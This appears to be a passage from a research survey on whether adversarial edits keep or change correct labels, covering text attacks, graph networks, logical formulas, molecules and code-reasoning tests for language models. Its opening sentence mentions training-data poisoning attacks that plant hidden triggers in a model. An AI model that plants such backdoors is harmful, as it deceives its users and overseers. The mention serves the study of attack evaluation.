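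Invalid examples can also inflate the success of attacks on training data, where an attacker plants altered texts so that a model later responds to a hidden trigger. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) asked people to label the sentiment of such texts. In several earlier attacks that were supposed to plant only correctly labelled texts, the sentiment often didn't match the label, which made the attacks more effective.

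### Asking people for the label

Ratings of meaning are only indirect evidence about a label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked people for the label directly. They ran nine attacks on classifiers for film and business reviews and showed 378 people a selection of the altered texts that fooled the classifiers. Each person labelled five altered and five unaltered texts as positive or negative, and never saw two versions of the same text. Their answers matched the dataset's label for 88.8% of the unaltered texts and 71.9% of the altered ones.

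The attacks differed greatly, and their results largely follow where they get their substitutes:

| Source of substitutes | Altered texts that people gave the original label |
|---|---|
| Counter-fitted word vectors | IGA 87.5%, Kuleshov 86.8%, TextFooler 85.9%, FGA 84.2% |
| Thesaurus | PWWS (WordNet) 74.8%, PSO (HowNet) 63.5% |
| Language model that fills gaps | BERTAttack 71.1%, BAE 55.4%, CLARE 55.4% |

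The first four didn't differ significantly from unaltered text, while BAE and CLARE scored little better than chance. The attacks also differ in how they search and how many words they may change, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of counter-fitting. The number of changed words didn't detectably affect the labels, though readers found texts with more changes more suspicious and less clear.

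The figure of 71.9% has two possible explanations. If people label altered texts as reliably as unaltered ones, the edits must have reversed the sentiment of about 22% of the texts. If the edits reversed no sentiment but garbled some texts so badly that people guessed, they must have garbled about 44%. Both probably happened, and we can't separate the two effects when annotators have only two answers to choose from. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by letting annotators say they couldn't tell.

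Texts from TextFooler usually kept their sentiment, although Morris and colleagues' workers were on average unsure whether the texts had kept their meaning. An edit can change a text's meaning without changing its sentiment. For example, "gargantuan character interaction" doesn't mean "great character interaction", but few readers would take it for a complaint. For measuring how often a sentiment classifier makes a mistake, TextFooler's original success rates are probably more accurate than the 5% to 14% that remained on reviews under strict thresholds. This conclusion applies only to short reviews, since Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words.

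In 2021, Wang and colleagues found a much higher rate of bad examples when they built Adversarial GLUE, a benchmark of altered texts for several language tasks. They applied 14 attack methods, had people check the results, and filtered out about 90% of the examples because these either changed the meaning or misled the annotators too. Their standard was stricter than requiring the label to stay the same. Their tasks also included deciding whether one text implies another. Hahn and colleagues found that many separate edits can change the answer in such tasks.

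Attacks on well-defended classifiers may need more drastic changes to the text. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an entry in a competition to fool detectors of false claims. Human raters found that 7% of its sampled texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Almost all of these texts targeted a classifier trained on adversarial examples. The team attributes the poor results to deleting words and to using a language model that filled gaps with plausible words, including antonyms.

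### Keeping the meaning and keeping the label

Even a perfect test of whether an edit preserves meaning would sometimes be wrong about whether it preserves the label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that decides whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore", an old word for "why", keeps the meaning but may change the correct label from Modern to Early Modern. The same swap would not change the label if the task were to judge sentiment.

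An edit can also change a text's meaning without changing its label. Morris and colleagues give "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" as an example of changed meaning, since Shakespeare wrote "summer's". The altered line is still Early Modern English, so a label for the language would stay the same.

Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, therefore replaced the similarity test with a test of the label. Their attack, PLAT, blanks out a phrase and has a language model propose up to 5,000 replacements. A second language model, which has learned from labelled texts, estimates how likely each replacement $b$ is in its context if the text has label $y$. Writing this likelihood as $L(b \mid y)$, PLAT computes

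$$R = \frac{L(b \mid y)}{\max_{y' \neq y} L(b \mid y')}$$

and rejects the replacement if $R$ is below 1. Suppose a negative review says that the quality of the food "has really plummeted", and the attack tries "soared". If the likelihood of "soared" is 0.001 for negative reviews and 0.004 for positive ones, $R$ is 0.25 and PLAT discards it. CLARE, which relies on sentence similarity, did replace "plummeted" with "soared" in this review, and it turned "I love this place" into "I hate this place" in another. PLAT's versions were "has also somewhat plummeted" and "I can't recommend Aptopia enough". The second is still praise, but for a place that the original never mentioned.

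Sixty volunteers judged 100 successful attacks by each method on Yelp reviews:

| Attack | Sentiment preserved | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| PLAT | 77.1% | 39.8% |
| CLARE | 49.8% | 33.3% |

The filter depends on a model that can make mistakes. If it judged every phrase as the attacked classifier does, it would reject most of the swaps that work, including the genuine adversarial examples. It helps only where the two models disagree and the filter is right. Lei and colleagues also checked labels with people only for sentiment. In another task, the label marks whether a sentence answers a question. For a question about what migrating birds usually follow, PLAT changed "typically follow mountain ranges" to "typically take advantages from larger mountain ranges". It is doubtful whether the new sentence still answers the question.

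### Language models as judges

Because human judgements are expensive, some researchers now also ask language models. *Q-FAKER* (2025) used four people and ChatGPT to assess its altered texts, and Guo and colleagues cite a language model's assessment as evidence that their altered texts keep the original meaning.

In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) studied what a language model's internal states reveal about a text, and needed edits that change one property and preserve another. For example, an edit might reverse a review's opinion of the food but keep its opinion of the service. Two language models compared the versions without being told which was the original. Klein kept a pair only if both models judged that the intended property had changed, the other had stayed the same, and nothing else important had changed.

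People had written the edits to the restaurant reviews, and human labels confirmed that the opinion of the service was unchanged. The two judges together accepted only 41% of these 210 pairs. Some rejections may have been correct, because the judges could also reject a pair for clumsy wording or another change of meaning. But the judges agreed only poorly to moderately. In a trial run on product reviews, they missed real changes caused by adding or removing a negation, so Klein used a word list to detect those changes instead.

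Two language models reread the accepted negation edits and rated 12% to 22% of them as badly written or as having changed the opinion, its strength or a fact. Changing "not good" to "bad", for instance, keeps a review negative but makes it harsher. Human labels were available only for the restaurant reviews, so agreement with people on the other texts is unknown. One of the two models had also written the edits to the product reviews, so it may have rated those more leniently.

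### How this differs from code

When the task is to predict a program's output, the rules of the programming language determine the correct label, and anyone who runs the program gets the same answer. For text, readers decide the label, so it depends on which readers a researcher asks and how the question is worded. Some labels for code are also a matter of judgement, such as whether a function is defective, and running the program doesn't settle them.

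Human answers are also less exact than the output of a program like `total`, which returns a definite number, such as 3 or 7, for a given list. Morris and colleagues had ten people choose one of five ratings for each pair, and on average only about five of them chose the most common rating. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 11% of answers differed from the dataset's label even when the reviews were unaltered. Researchers can estimate what share of an attack's examples is valid, but they can't prove that any one example is valid, as they sometimes can for code.

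Checking text and checking code also differ in cost. Morris and colleagues paid 6 cents per judgement, or 60 cents for ten judgements on one pair. At that price, checking all 25,283 successful examples that Dyrmishi and colleagues generated would have cost about $15,000. Spinellis and colleagues automatically ran far more altered programs than that. But when code does need human judgement, text is cheaper to check, because almost anyone can label a film review, while Kushigian and colleagues needed about five minutes of expert attention per mutant.

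### Whether training can tolerate wrong labels

In a test, every invalid example counts towards the error rate. Training data can include a few, because a classifier can still learn the right answer if most examples of a given kind have the right label. On this view, occasionally keeping the label "positive" after moving "better" towards "worse", as in Sato and colleagues' work, does little harm.

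Lei and colleagues found some support for this when they trained classifiers on PLAT's altered reviews, with and without the label filter, and tested them on ordinary reviews. Removing the filter reduced accuracy from 88.8% to 87.3%, or from 89.2% to 88.6% when the training data also included the original reviews.

Morris and colleagues found that adding TextFooler's examples to the training data slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary film reviews, while adding those from the stricter version slightly raised it. TextFooler supplied 7,382 examples and the stricter version only 825, so the quality of the examples may not be the only reason for the difference. Neither set made the classifier significantly harder to attack.

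Xu and colleagues saw more serious damage when they trained a classifier on examples from HotFlip, an attack that often replaces words with unrelated ones, such as "hard" with "ginko". The classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews barely changed, from 96.8% to 96.6%, but its accuracy under another HotFlip attack fell from 75.3% to 61.2%. They suspect that the poor quality of the examples caused the drop. Training on TextFooler's examples instead raised accuracy under the HotFlip attack to 80.1%.

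## Graphs, logical formulas and molecules

After someone edits a graph, logical formula or molecule, a calculation or laboratory test can sometimes determine the correct label. With film reviews, someone has to read the edited text to decide whether it is still positive.

### Graphs made by a known rule

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as scientific papers joined by citations. A graph neural network predicts a node's class, such as a paper's topic, from the features of the node and its neighbours. Attackers add or remove a few edges at a node until the prediction changes. Nobody can tell by looking at a large graph whether a node still belongs to its class, so researchers usually just limit the number of edges changed.

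Some also require every node to keep its number of edges. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, explain why an edit that meets this requirement can still change the label. If one edge joins two biology papers and another joins two physics papers, an edit can swap their ends so that each biology paper is joined to a physics paper. Every paper keeps its number of edges, but neither edge now joins papers on the same subject.

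Gosch and colleagues therefore generated graphs of 1,000 nodes by a rule they knew. They assigned each node to one of two classes by coin flip, then gave it 21 random numbers as features, with averages that depended on the class. They joined two nodes with a probability of 0.63% if they shared a class and 0.15% if they didn't, so a typical node has about three neighbours of its own class and fewer than one of the other.

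Anyone who knows the rule can calculate which class is more likely for any node. Roughly, each neighbour in class A multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.63/0.15, or 4.2, and each neighbour in class B divides them by 4.2. Suppose a node has three neighbours in A and one in B, and its features favour neither class. The odds are then about 18 to 1 for A. Two new edges to B nodes make the odds even, and a third makes B 4.2 times as likely as A. Gosch and colleagues treat the more likely class as the correct label, so the label changes with the third edge.

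They joined each test node to nodes of the other class and calculated how often the correct label changed. The answer depends on how well the features identify the class without any edges:

| Edges added | Features alone 68% accurate | 83% accurate | 93% accurate | 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 14.1% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
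| As many as the node had | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Two more than the node had | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

These limits are low for the field. Other studies limit only the total number of changed edges, often to a few per cent of all edges. In Cora, a widely used citation graph, 5% is 263 edges, and an attacker may make all of these changes around a handful of nodes.

### Robustness past the point where the label changes

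Gosch and colleagues call a network over-robust at a node if the node's correct label changes but the network keeps its old prediction. Tramèr and colleagues found the same failure with altered digits. With two classes, counting over-robust predictions together with ordinary adversarial examples measures exact-in-the-ball risk on the nodes the network originally got right.

Gosch and colleagues measured how much of a network's robustness is over-robustness by comparing the total number of edge changes its prediction withstands with the number it withstands before the correct label changes. For example, if a network keeps its prediction through four edge changes but the fourth changes the correct label, a quarter of its robustness is over-robustness.

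All the graph networks tested were over-robust when edges mattered for the label. For the graph convolutional network, a standard design, the share was 30.3% when the features alone gave 59% accuracy and the attack could change as many edges as the node had. That attack was deliberately weak, joining the node to the most similar-looking nodes of the other class. Under Nettack, an established attack that looks for damaging edges, the network changed its prediction sooner and the share was 11.4%. Ranking networks by ordinary robustness gave the same order as ranking them by robustness up to the label change when attacks were strong, but the order could change considerably when they were weak.

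This seems to happen partly because these networks use the features of a node's neighbours but not the neighbours' known labels. When Gosch and colleagues spread the known labels along the graph's edges and combined the result with the network's predictions, the figure fell from 30.3% to 20.9%, with no loss of accuracy.

The calculation requires knowing the rule that generated the graph, which is unknown for real graphs. On Cora-ML, a real citation graph, a graph convolutional network's prediction for a node with one edge typically stayed the same after more than ten changes. Gosch and colleagues suspect over-robustness but had no correct labels for the changed graphs to confirm it. Their main random model also has only two classes and produces few of the very highly connected nodes found in many real networks, though they tried a second model that does produce them.

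Whether the label changes is also debatable. The coin flip fixed each node's class before any edge existed, so adding edges changes only which class is more likely given the evidence. Even without any edits, the more likely class is wrong for about 8% of nodes in the 68% column. A spammer who starts following many honest users is still a spammer, and a detector that keeps classifying the account as a spammer's is right. Over-robustness is clearly a fault only if the label is supposed to depend on the edges, as when the task is to say which community a person now belongs to.

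### Formulas with a known new answer

A logical formula has no hidden class for the evidence to miss. The satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. In the usual form, a formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, and each clause joins variables or their negations with "or":

$$(a \lor b) \land (\lnot a \lor b) \land (a \lor \lnot b)$$

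Here $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". Trying all four combinations of values shows that the formula is true only when $a$ and $b are both true. Adding the clause $(\lnot a \lor \lnot b)$, which is true only when at least one of them is false, makes the formula unsatisfiable. Adding $(b \lor \lnot c)$ instead, where $c$ is a new variable, keeps it satisfiable. We can tell this without solving the longer formula, because $b$ is true in the known solution and this makes the new clause true.

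Adding a single literal can also make the formula satisfiable again. If the clause that made it unsatisfiable becomes $(\lnot a \lor \lnot b \lor c)$, setting all three variables to true satisfies the formula.

Solving a large formula from scratch can take impractically long, so labelling thousands of edited formulas that way isn't an option. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, use only edits whose new answer they can prove without a solver:

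| Original formula | Permitted edit | Why the label stays |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable, with a known solution | Add or remove variables in clauses, if each clause keeps at least one entry that the solution makes true | The old solution still works |
| Unsatisfiable | Remove entries from clauses, if no clause becomes empty | A shorter clause is harder to satisfy |
| Unsatisfiable | Add any clauses | More demands can't make an impossible set possible |

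These edits can be large because a formula changed by these rules is always a well-formed formula with a known answer, whereas a photograph changed enough no longer shows anything to label. Geisler and colleagues limit the size of their edits only to control how far the test formulas move from the training data. They also mention an edit that predictably reverses the label, though their attacks on satisfiability don't use it. Adding clauses that contradict each other, such as $a$ and $\lnot a$, makes any formula unsatisfiable.

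They attacked NeuroSAT, a graph neural network that predicts whether a formula is satisfiable. The attack could change 5% of the entries or add 25% more clauses:

| Formulas | Accuracy without edits | With random edits | With the worst edits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 40 variables | 89.1% | 86.4% | 50.0% |
| 50 to 100 variables | 81.1% | 78.6% | 39.4% |

Half of the formulas are satisfiable, so always answering "unsatisfiable" would score 50% even after these edits. NeuroSAT lost accuracy mostly on satisfiable formulas, where its accuracy fell below 20%. Changing 0.2% of the entries was enough to push it below half. NeuroSAT's developers suspect that it answers "satisfiable" only after finding a solution, in which case the edits may make solutions harder to find. Further training on edited formulas raised the scores under attack only to 54.0% and 44.4%.

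NeuroSAT's training data already contained label-changing edits. The program that generates the formulas adds random clauses until a formula becomes unsatisfiable, then stores it with a copy that lacks the last clause. So NeuroSAT had learned to distinguish fairly well between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas that differ by one clause, but it still made mistakes after edits that did not change the label.

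### Routes that change predictably

Geisler and colleagues also edited routing problems, where the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Here the correct answer does change, but in a known way. Inserting a new city $Z$ between neighbouring cities $P$ and $Q$ on the best route lengthens the trip by the detour

$$d(P,Z) + d(Z,Q) - d(P,Q)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two cities. If this detour is shorter than the one for any other pair of cities, the old route with $Z$ inserted there is the new best route. To see why, take any round trip that includes $Z$ and remove $Z$ from it. What remains is a trip through the old cities, which can't be shorter than the old best route. Every new trip is therefore at least as long as the old best route plus the shortest detour, and inserting $Z$ between $P$ and $Q$ achieves exactly that length.

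For example, suppose four cities are at the corners of a square with sides of 10 km, and a fifth is added 1 km outside the middle of the bottom side. The detour between the bottom corners is 0.2 km, and the next shortest detour, between two diagonally opposite corners, is about 3 km. The best route therefore grows from 40 km to 40.2 km. With 20 cities, the test compares 190 pairs, while there are about $6 \times 10^{16}$ possible round trips.

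Adding five cities seriously worsened the performance of two networks. One decides whether a round trip within a given length exists, and after the attack it was wrong in most cases where one did. The other proposes the route itself, and its routes became more than 2% longer than the best ones, about as bad as those a simple rule of thumb finds on unedited maps. The routing edits and the edits to satisfiable formulas both start from a known solution, so a solver still has to run once on each original problem.

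### Activity cliffs in molecules

No comparable rule predicts how strongly a new molecule will act on a protein in the body, so chemists have to make the molecule and test it. Similar molecules usually have similar effects, but replacing one atom can make a molecule collide with part of the protein or lose an important bond to it. An activity cliff is a pair of molecules with very similar structures but very different potencies.

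Van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022), in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, built a benchmark, MoleculeACE, from published measurements on 30 biological targets. They count a pair of molecules as a cliff if the two are more than 90% similar by at least one of three measures and differ at least tenfold in potency. A software bug had mislabelled some pairs, and *Correction to “Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs”* (2023) gives the revised figures. Depending on the target, 9% to 54% of the molecules belong to at least one cliff. All 24 prediction methods struggled with these molecules, with typical errors of 0.58 to 1.74 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of roughly 4 to 55 in potency.

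Newer models predict better overall but still do worse on cliffs. In *Tabular foundation models for in-context prediction of molecular properties*, Ben Hicham, Rittig and colleagues (2026) combined a network pretrained on artificial tables with ready-made embeddings of molecules. It was the best or tied for best on all 30 targets. Its errors were mostly larger on cliff molecules than on others, and the difference was not significant on just two targets.

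In *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?*, Surendran and Miranda-Quintana (2026) trained networks to push apart the embeddings of molecules with different potencies. The embeddings separated, but the potency predictions did not clearly improve. Separating a network's embeddings of "good" and "bad", or of `break` and `continue`, might likewise not be enough to make its answers right.

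*GraphCliff* (2025) notes that MoleculeACE marks which molecules belong to a cliff but doesn't list the pairs. A large error on such a molecule therefore doesn't show that the model gave both partners the same potency. *Towards Generalist Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports a more direct test on pairs of similar molecules with opposite labels. On 55 pairs whose molecules a decision tree couldn't tell apart, two small language models classified both molecules correctly in 22 and 21 pairs. After training that included explanations derived from decision trees, they got 34 and 38 pairs right.

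The number of cliffs depends on how similarity is measured. *The Geometry of Activity Cliffs* (2026) argues more generally that closeness is a property of the chosen representation, not of the molecules themselves. The problem appears in a benchmark from *When Molecular Similarity Works* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which splits the partners in each cliff between training and test data where possible. Five models had at least 15% higher errors in the regions with the most severe cliffs. But the average similarity of the pairs was only about 0.04 to 0.11, on a scale where 1 means that two molecules have the same structural features. Most of these pairs are not close relatives, so part of the extra error may come from molecules with unusual property values.

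Severe cliffs are rare among very similar molecules. *PAD4-DB* lists 12,071 pairs of inhibitors of one enzyme with a similarity of at least 0.8, and only 94 of these pairs (0.8%) differ in potency a hundredfold or more. By contrast, Kushigian and colleagues' estimates imply that about 97% of small edits to Java programs change what the program does. The two figures use very different standards, since any change in a program's behaviour counts, but only a hundredfold difference in potency counts for molecules. Still, a small change usually leaves a molecule's potency roughly the same but alters a program's behaviour.

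Chemists can predict where a molecule is sensitive better than they can predict which change will matter. Cuccarese (*Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry*, 2026) analysed 25 million pairs of molecules that differ by one small modification. His model ranked the position most prone to activity cliffs first 53% of the time, versus 27% for random guessing. Predicting the right modification from structure alone failed. The rank correlation was 0.27, and it was negative for unfamiliar types of molecule.

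### What carries over to programs

Running an edited program gives its new output, much as Gosch and colleagues' calculation gives a node's new label, and requires no assumption about how the program was written. Running a program doesn't supply defect labels, but a researcher could generate artificial programs from exact specifications, so that any departure from the specification is a defect. Results on these programs might not hold for code that people write, just as results on random graphs might not hold for citation networks.

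Proving the new answer in advance works for programs too. Behaviour-preserving edits are one example, but edits can also change the answer predictably, as in the routing problems. If `return s` becomes `return s + 1` in the `continue` version of `total`, the result for [3, -1, 4] rises from 7 to 8, which we can tell without running the program. Some defect labels allow the same reasoning. A C function whose first statement always writes past the end of a block of memory has a security flaw whatever the rest of the function does, just as two contradictory clauses make any formula unsatisfiable. Proving that an edit makes a function secure is harder, because removing one flaw doesn't rule out others.

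Other labels have to be measured again, as with molecules. Someone has to time an edited program, and the result varies a little between runs. For a defect that no proof covers, an expert has to read the edited function. Researchers can avoid some of this work by using existing pairs, such as a flawed function and its repaired version, as chemists do with molecules that have already been tested. Both versions then have labels, but researchers can't choose which token differs.

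## Tests that change the correct answer on purpose

Most tests of code models keep the correct label fixed and count a changed prediction as an error. A test can also change the correct label, so that a model is wrong if it keeps its old prediction. For example, changing `continue` to `break` in `total` changes the result for [3, -1, 4] from 7 to 3. A model that still predicts 7 makes the same kind of mistake as the image classifiers that kept predicting 3 after Tramèr and colleagues had changed the digit to a 5.

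Researchers who study ordinary text popularized such tests in 2020. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner and colleagues had experts slightly edit test examples from ten datasets, usually to change the correct answer. Models scored up to 25% lower on these "contrast sets" than on the originals. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid people to rewrite film reviews just enough to reverse the sentiment. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did badly on the rewritten ones.

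Someone had to write and label each of those edits, but in arithmetic a formula can supply the new answer. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) changed the names and numbers in mathematical word problems and found that models' scores varied considerably. A new number usually changes the answer but lets the solver follow the same steps, whereas an edited keyword can change the steps too.

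### Edited programs with new outputs

In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) asked ten language models for a program's output on a given input, then asked again after making one small edit to the program. They borrowed the edits from mutation testing: swapping arithmetic, comparison or logical operators, or changing a number or a keyword (for example, `continue` to `break`).

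For each program and input, a script made every such edit separately. It discarded any version that stopped with an error or still gave the original output. From the rest, it chose the version whose executed lines most closely matched the original's, so that the edit would not make the program much easier to run.

In the `continue` version of `total`, the change to `break` would fail this filter on the input [3, 4, -1], because both versions return 7. It would pass on [3, -1, 4]. It would also change the result on [-1, 3, 4], from 7 to 0, but the edited program would never reach the addition, so the script would prefer an edit such as changing `+` to `-`, after which the same lines still run.

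The script ran both versions to get the old and new answers, so Yang and colleagues could count errors and also "reversions", in which a model gives the other version's output. For example, answering 5 for the `break` version is an error but not a reversion, because the other version outputs 7.

They used two sets of list-processing programs. GPT-4o wrote 112 common functions, such as searching and sorting. The other 100 were unfamiliar combinations of basic list operations, which a program drew at random from a small language and translated into Python. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for six of the ten models, and the reversion rate on edited common functions:

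| Model | Common, original | Common, edited | Reversions | Invented, original | Invented, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 91.7 | 37.3 | 54.0 | 45.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 99.6 | 73.4 | 26.1 | 85.7 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 80.1 | 16.0 | 91.3 | 93.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 100 | 95.7 | 3.0 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 98.2 | 0.6 | 97.7 | 98.9 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 98.5 |

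The invented programs serve as a control. Editing them made almost no difference to any model's score, so the edits don't seem to make programs harder for a model to run. The edits lowered scores only where the model could recognise the original. DeepSeek-Coder-33B gave the original function's output for more than half of the edited common functions, but gave the edited function's output for only 2.3% of the originals. On invented programs, the two rates were 7.6% and 7.0%.

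The last three models in the table, all reasoning models released in early 2025, almost never made this mistake. They could still distinguish the familiar version from the edited one, however. Yang and colleagues showed o3-mini both versions, without telling it that one was an edited copy, and asked it to pick the one it was more confident about. It picked the original for 97.4% of the common functions and 50.8% of the invented ones.

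Function names may explain part of the difference between the two sets. The common functions have names such as `binary_search`, which an edited copy keeps although it no longer searches correctly. The invented functions have names like `f1`. A model that relies on the name would give the original answer even if it had never memorised the code. Repeating the test with random names for the common functions would separate the effect of names from that of memorisation.

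The effect also occurs with programs the model did not see in training. GPT-4o lost 13 points after an edit on solutions to programming contests held before its training data ended, and 10 points on solutions to contests held long afterwards. Yang and colleagues suggest that new human-written programs contain many of the same patterns as old ones.

This experiment doesn't measure how often a keyword edit changes a program's behaviour, because the script discarded every edit that didn't change the output. The main results also combine all five kinds of edit, so they include no separate figure for `continue` and `break`.

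### New rules for old symbols

An experimenter can also change the correct answer by changing the language. Thimmaiah and colleagues gave models a program with formal rules for running it and asked for the final value of every variable. In their KeywordSwap condition, the rules exchange the meanings of `+` and `-`, `*` and `/`, `<` and `>`, `<=` and `>=`, `==` and `!=`, and "and" and "or", but leave `if`, `while`, `break` and `continue` unchanged. Their KeywordObf condition writes the operators and keywords in letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, so a model can learn what they mean only from the rules.

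These are the percentages of correct answers on the short programs adapted from human solutions. The rules were in the notation that describes each small step of a computation:

| Model | No rules supplied | Usual rules | Operators exchanged | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason in steps | 75 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ-32B | 93 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
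| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

Thimmaiah and colleagues summarise the losses from changed rules and more complex programs as "as much as 40-60% points", but DeepSeek-Qwen 32B lost 92 points when the operators were exchanged. The comparison with unfamiliar symbols is more informative than the size of the drop, because exchanged operators and unfamiliar symbols both require a model to look up every operator in the rules. QwQ-32B usually managed this when the symbols were unfamiliar, but almost never when they already had a meaning. Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama's score from 25% to 77% under the usual rules, but with exchanged operators the score fell from 5% to 2%.

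A model's score in this test depends on the notation used for the rules as well as on how strongly it relies on the operators' usual meanings. Thimmaiah and colleagues repeated the test with a second notation, which describes the same language in larger steps. With exchanged operators, QwQ-32B's score rose from 7% to 71%, while o3-mini's fell from 63% to 41%. These differences appeared even though most models could match single rules to their descriptions almost perfectly in both notations.

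Neither condition swaps the meanings of two familiar keywords. A version that swapped the meanings of `break` and `continue` would come closest to the keyword edits in the rest of this field.

#### Predicting whether a program runs

Marinov and colleagues used the same language and rules but asked for a much shorter answer, which states whether the program runs and, if not, which rule it breaks. They took 491 valid programs and made five invalid copies of each by inserting a `break` or a `continue` outside any loop, dividing by zero, taking the remainder of a division by zero, or using an undeclared variable. Adding one word, such as `break`, can change the correct label from "success" to "error".

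They tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters. On the short programs with the usual rules, the best three were right 97% to 99% of the time. With exchanged operators they scored 71% to 81%. These scores don't show that the models partly followed the new rules, because a model that ignored the exchange completely could score as high as 83%. It would still recognise the misplaced keywords, the undeclared variables and the remainders, whose symbol keeps its meaning, and it would accept most valid programs. It would reliably fail only on division by zero, now written with `*`, which is one of six equally large groups.

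This also helps explain why unfamiliar symbols did more harm than exchanged operators in this study, the opposite of what Thimmaiah and colleagues found. With unfamiliar symbols, a model can't use learned patterns to recognise a misplaced `break`. In that condition, accuracy fell more on the two keyword errors than on the other three.

Some answers count as wrong because of errors that are close to clerical. In a five-line program with a stray `continue`, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B correctly predicted an error but cited the rule for a stray `break`. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly explained a remainder by zero but gave the number of the next rule.

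The labels come from the procedure that inserted the errors, so they are all correct only if that procedure always put the error where the program would reach it.

#### Exchanged names in Python

A Python program can reassign the names of built-in functions. The line `print, len = len, print` makes `len` print things and `print` return a length. In a 2023 test, models see this line followed by either the original version of a function or a copy with the two names exchanged throughout, and must judge which version is more likely to be correct. Only the copy is correct, because the first line swapped what the names mean.

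*Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025) reports scores of 1.65% for GPT-4o-mini and 2.80% for GPT-4.1-nano when the models answered directly. A model that merely found the code confusing would guess and score near 50%, so these two must have preferred the familiar version almost every time. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.0% on a tenth of the test set.

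### Familiar patterns or long programs

Relying on familiar patterns isn't the only possible reason for a wrong answer. A model may follow the right rules and still lose track in a long program. Thimmaiah and colleagues tested this with longer programs, some translated from contest solutions by a language model and others produced by a random generator:

| | Short programs | Translated programs | Generated programs |
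|---|---|---|---|
| Median lines | 19 | 106 | 794 |
| Median steps in a run | 20 | 180 | 190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, usual rules | 99% | 94% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, operators exchanged | 98% | 87% | 39% |
| GPT-5-mini, usual rules | 100% | 95% | 55% |
| GPT-5-mini, operators exchanged | 79% | 65% | 17% |

On the generated programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave wrong answers about 30% of the time under the usual rules, where habits from ordinary code should help. Removing the rules raised its score only to 73%. A preference for familiar meanings can't explain these errors.

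Working out which lines of a program matter may be harder for the models than carrying out the steps. The median number of steps is nearly the same for the translated and the generated programs, yet Gemini's score differs by 25 points between them. The generated programs have far more text and much deeper nesting, with `if` statements typically up to seven levels deep, and most of their lines never run. Thimmaiah and colleagues give a somewhat different explanation, blaming long runs and the need to track many values.

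The two causes also interact. When the operators were exchanged, Gemini's score fell by one point on short programs, seven on translated ones and 30 on generated ones. If Gemini had reverted to the old meaning at a small, constant rate per step, the drops on translated and generated programs should have been about the same.

The results from Yang and colleagues show a similar pattern in much shorter programs. On common functions, accuracy on the originals stayed high at every length, while accuracy on the edited copies fell as the functions got longer. At around 15 lines, DeepSeek-Coder-33B scored 80 points lower on the copies, for which it gave the original's output 77% of the time. Trouble running long functions should have lowered both scores, since the two versions execute nearly the same lines. Most likely, the model often couldn't run either version and answered by recognizing the function,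 which gives the right answer for the original. Its score of 46% on invented programs fits this explanation.

So a model might score high on familiar code without being able to run it, and a model that reverts to the familiar version may not have been able to run the program even if it had ignored that version. For the reasoning models of 2025, recognition was no longer much of a problem in short Python programs. Yang and colleagues couldn't tell whether length was a problem, because their invented programs have at most 24 lines.

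In a stricter test, Thimmaiah and colleagues had models list each rule they applied and each intermediate state, and counted an answer as correct only if the entire list was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on the short programs, 35%, although it had found the final values almost every time. Even a model that got each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, independently, would get only 36% of the lists entirely right. Exchanging the operators didn't lower Gemini's score on this task, so its mistakes there had little to do with the symbols' usual meanings.

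### Vulnerable functions and their patches

Running a program does not show whether it has a security flaw, but programmers have already made many label-changing edits by fixing such flaws. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, call an edit "label inverting" if it adds or removes a vulnerability. They started from Devign, the collection of C functions that Li and colleagues also used. Devign contains the vulnerable functions as they were before a fix but not the fixed versions, so Risse and Böhme retrieved those from the projects' histories, which gave them about 13,100 pairs.

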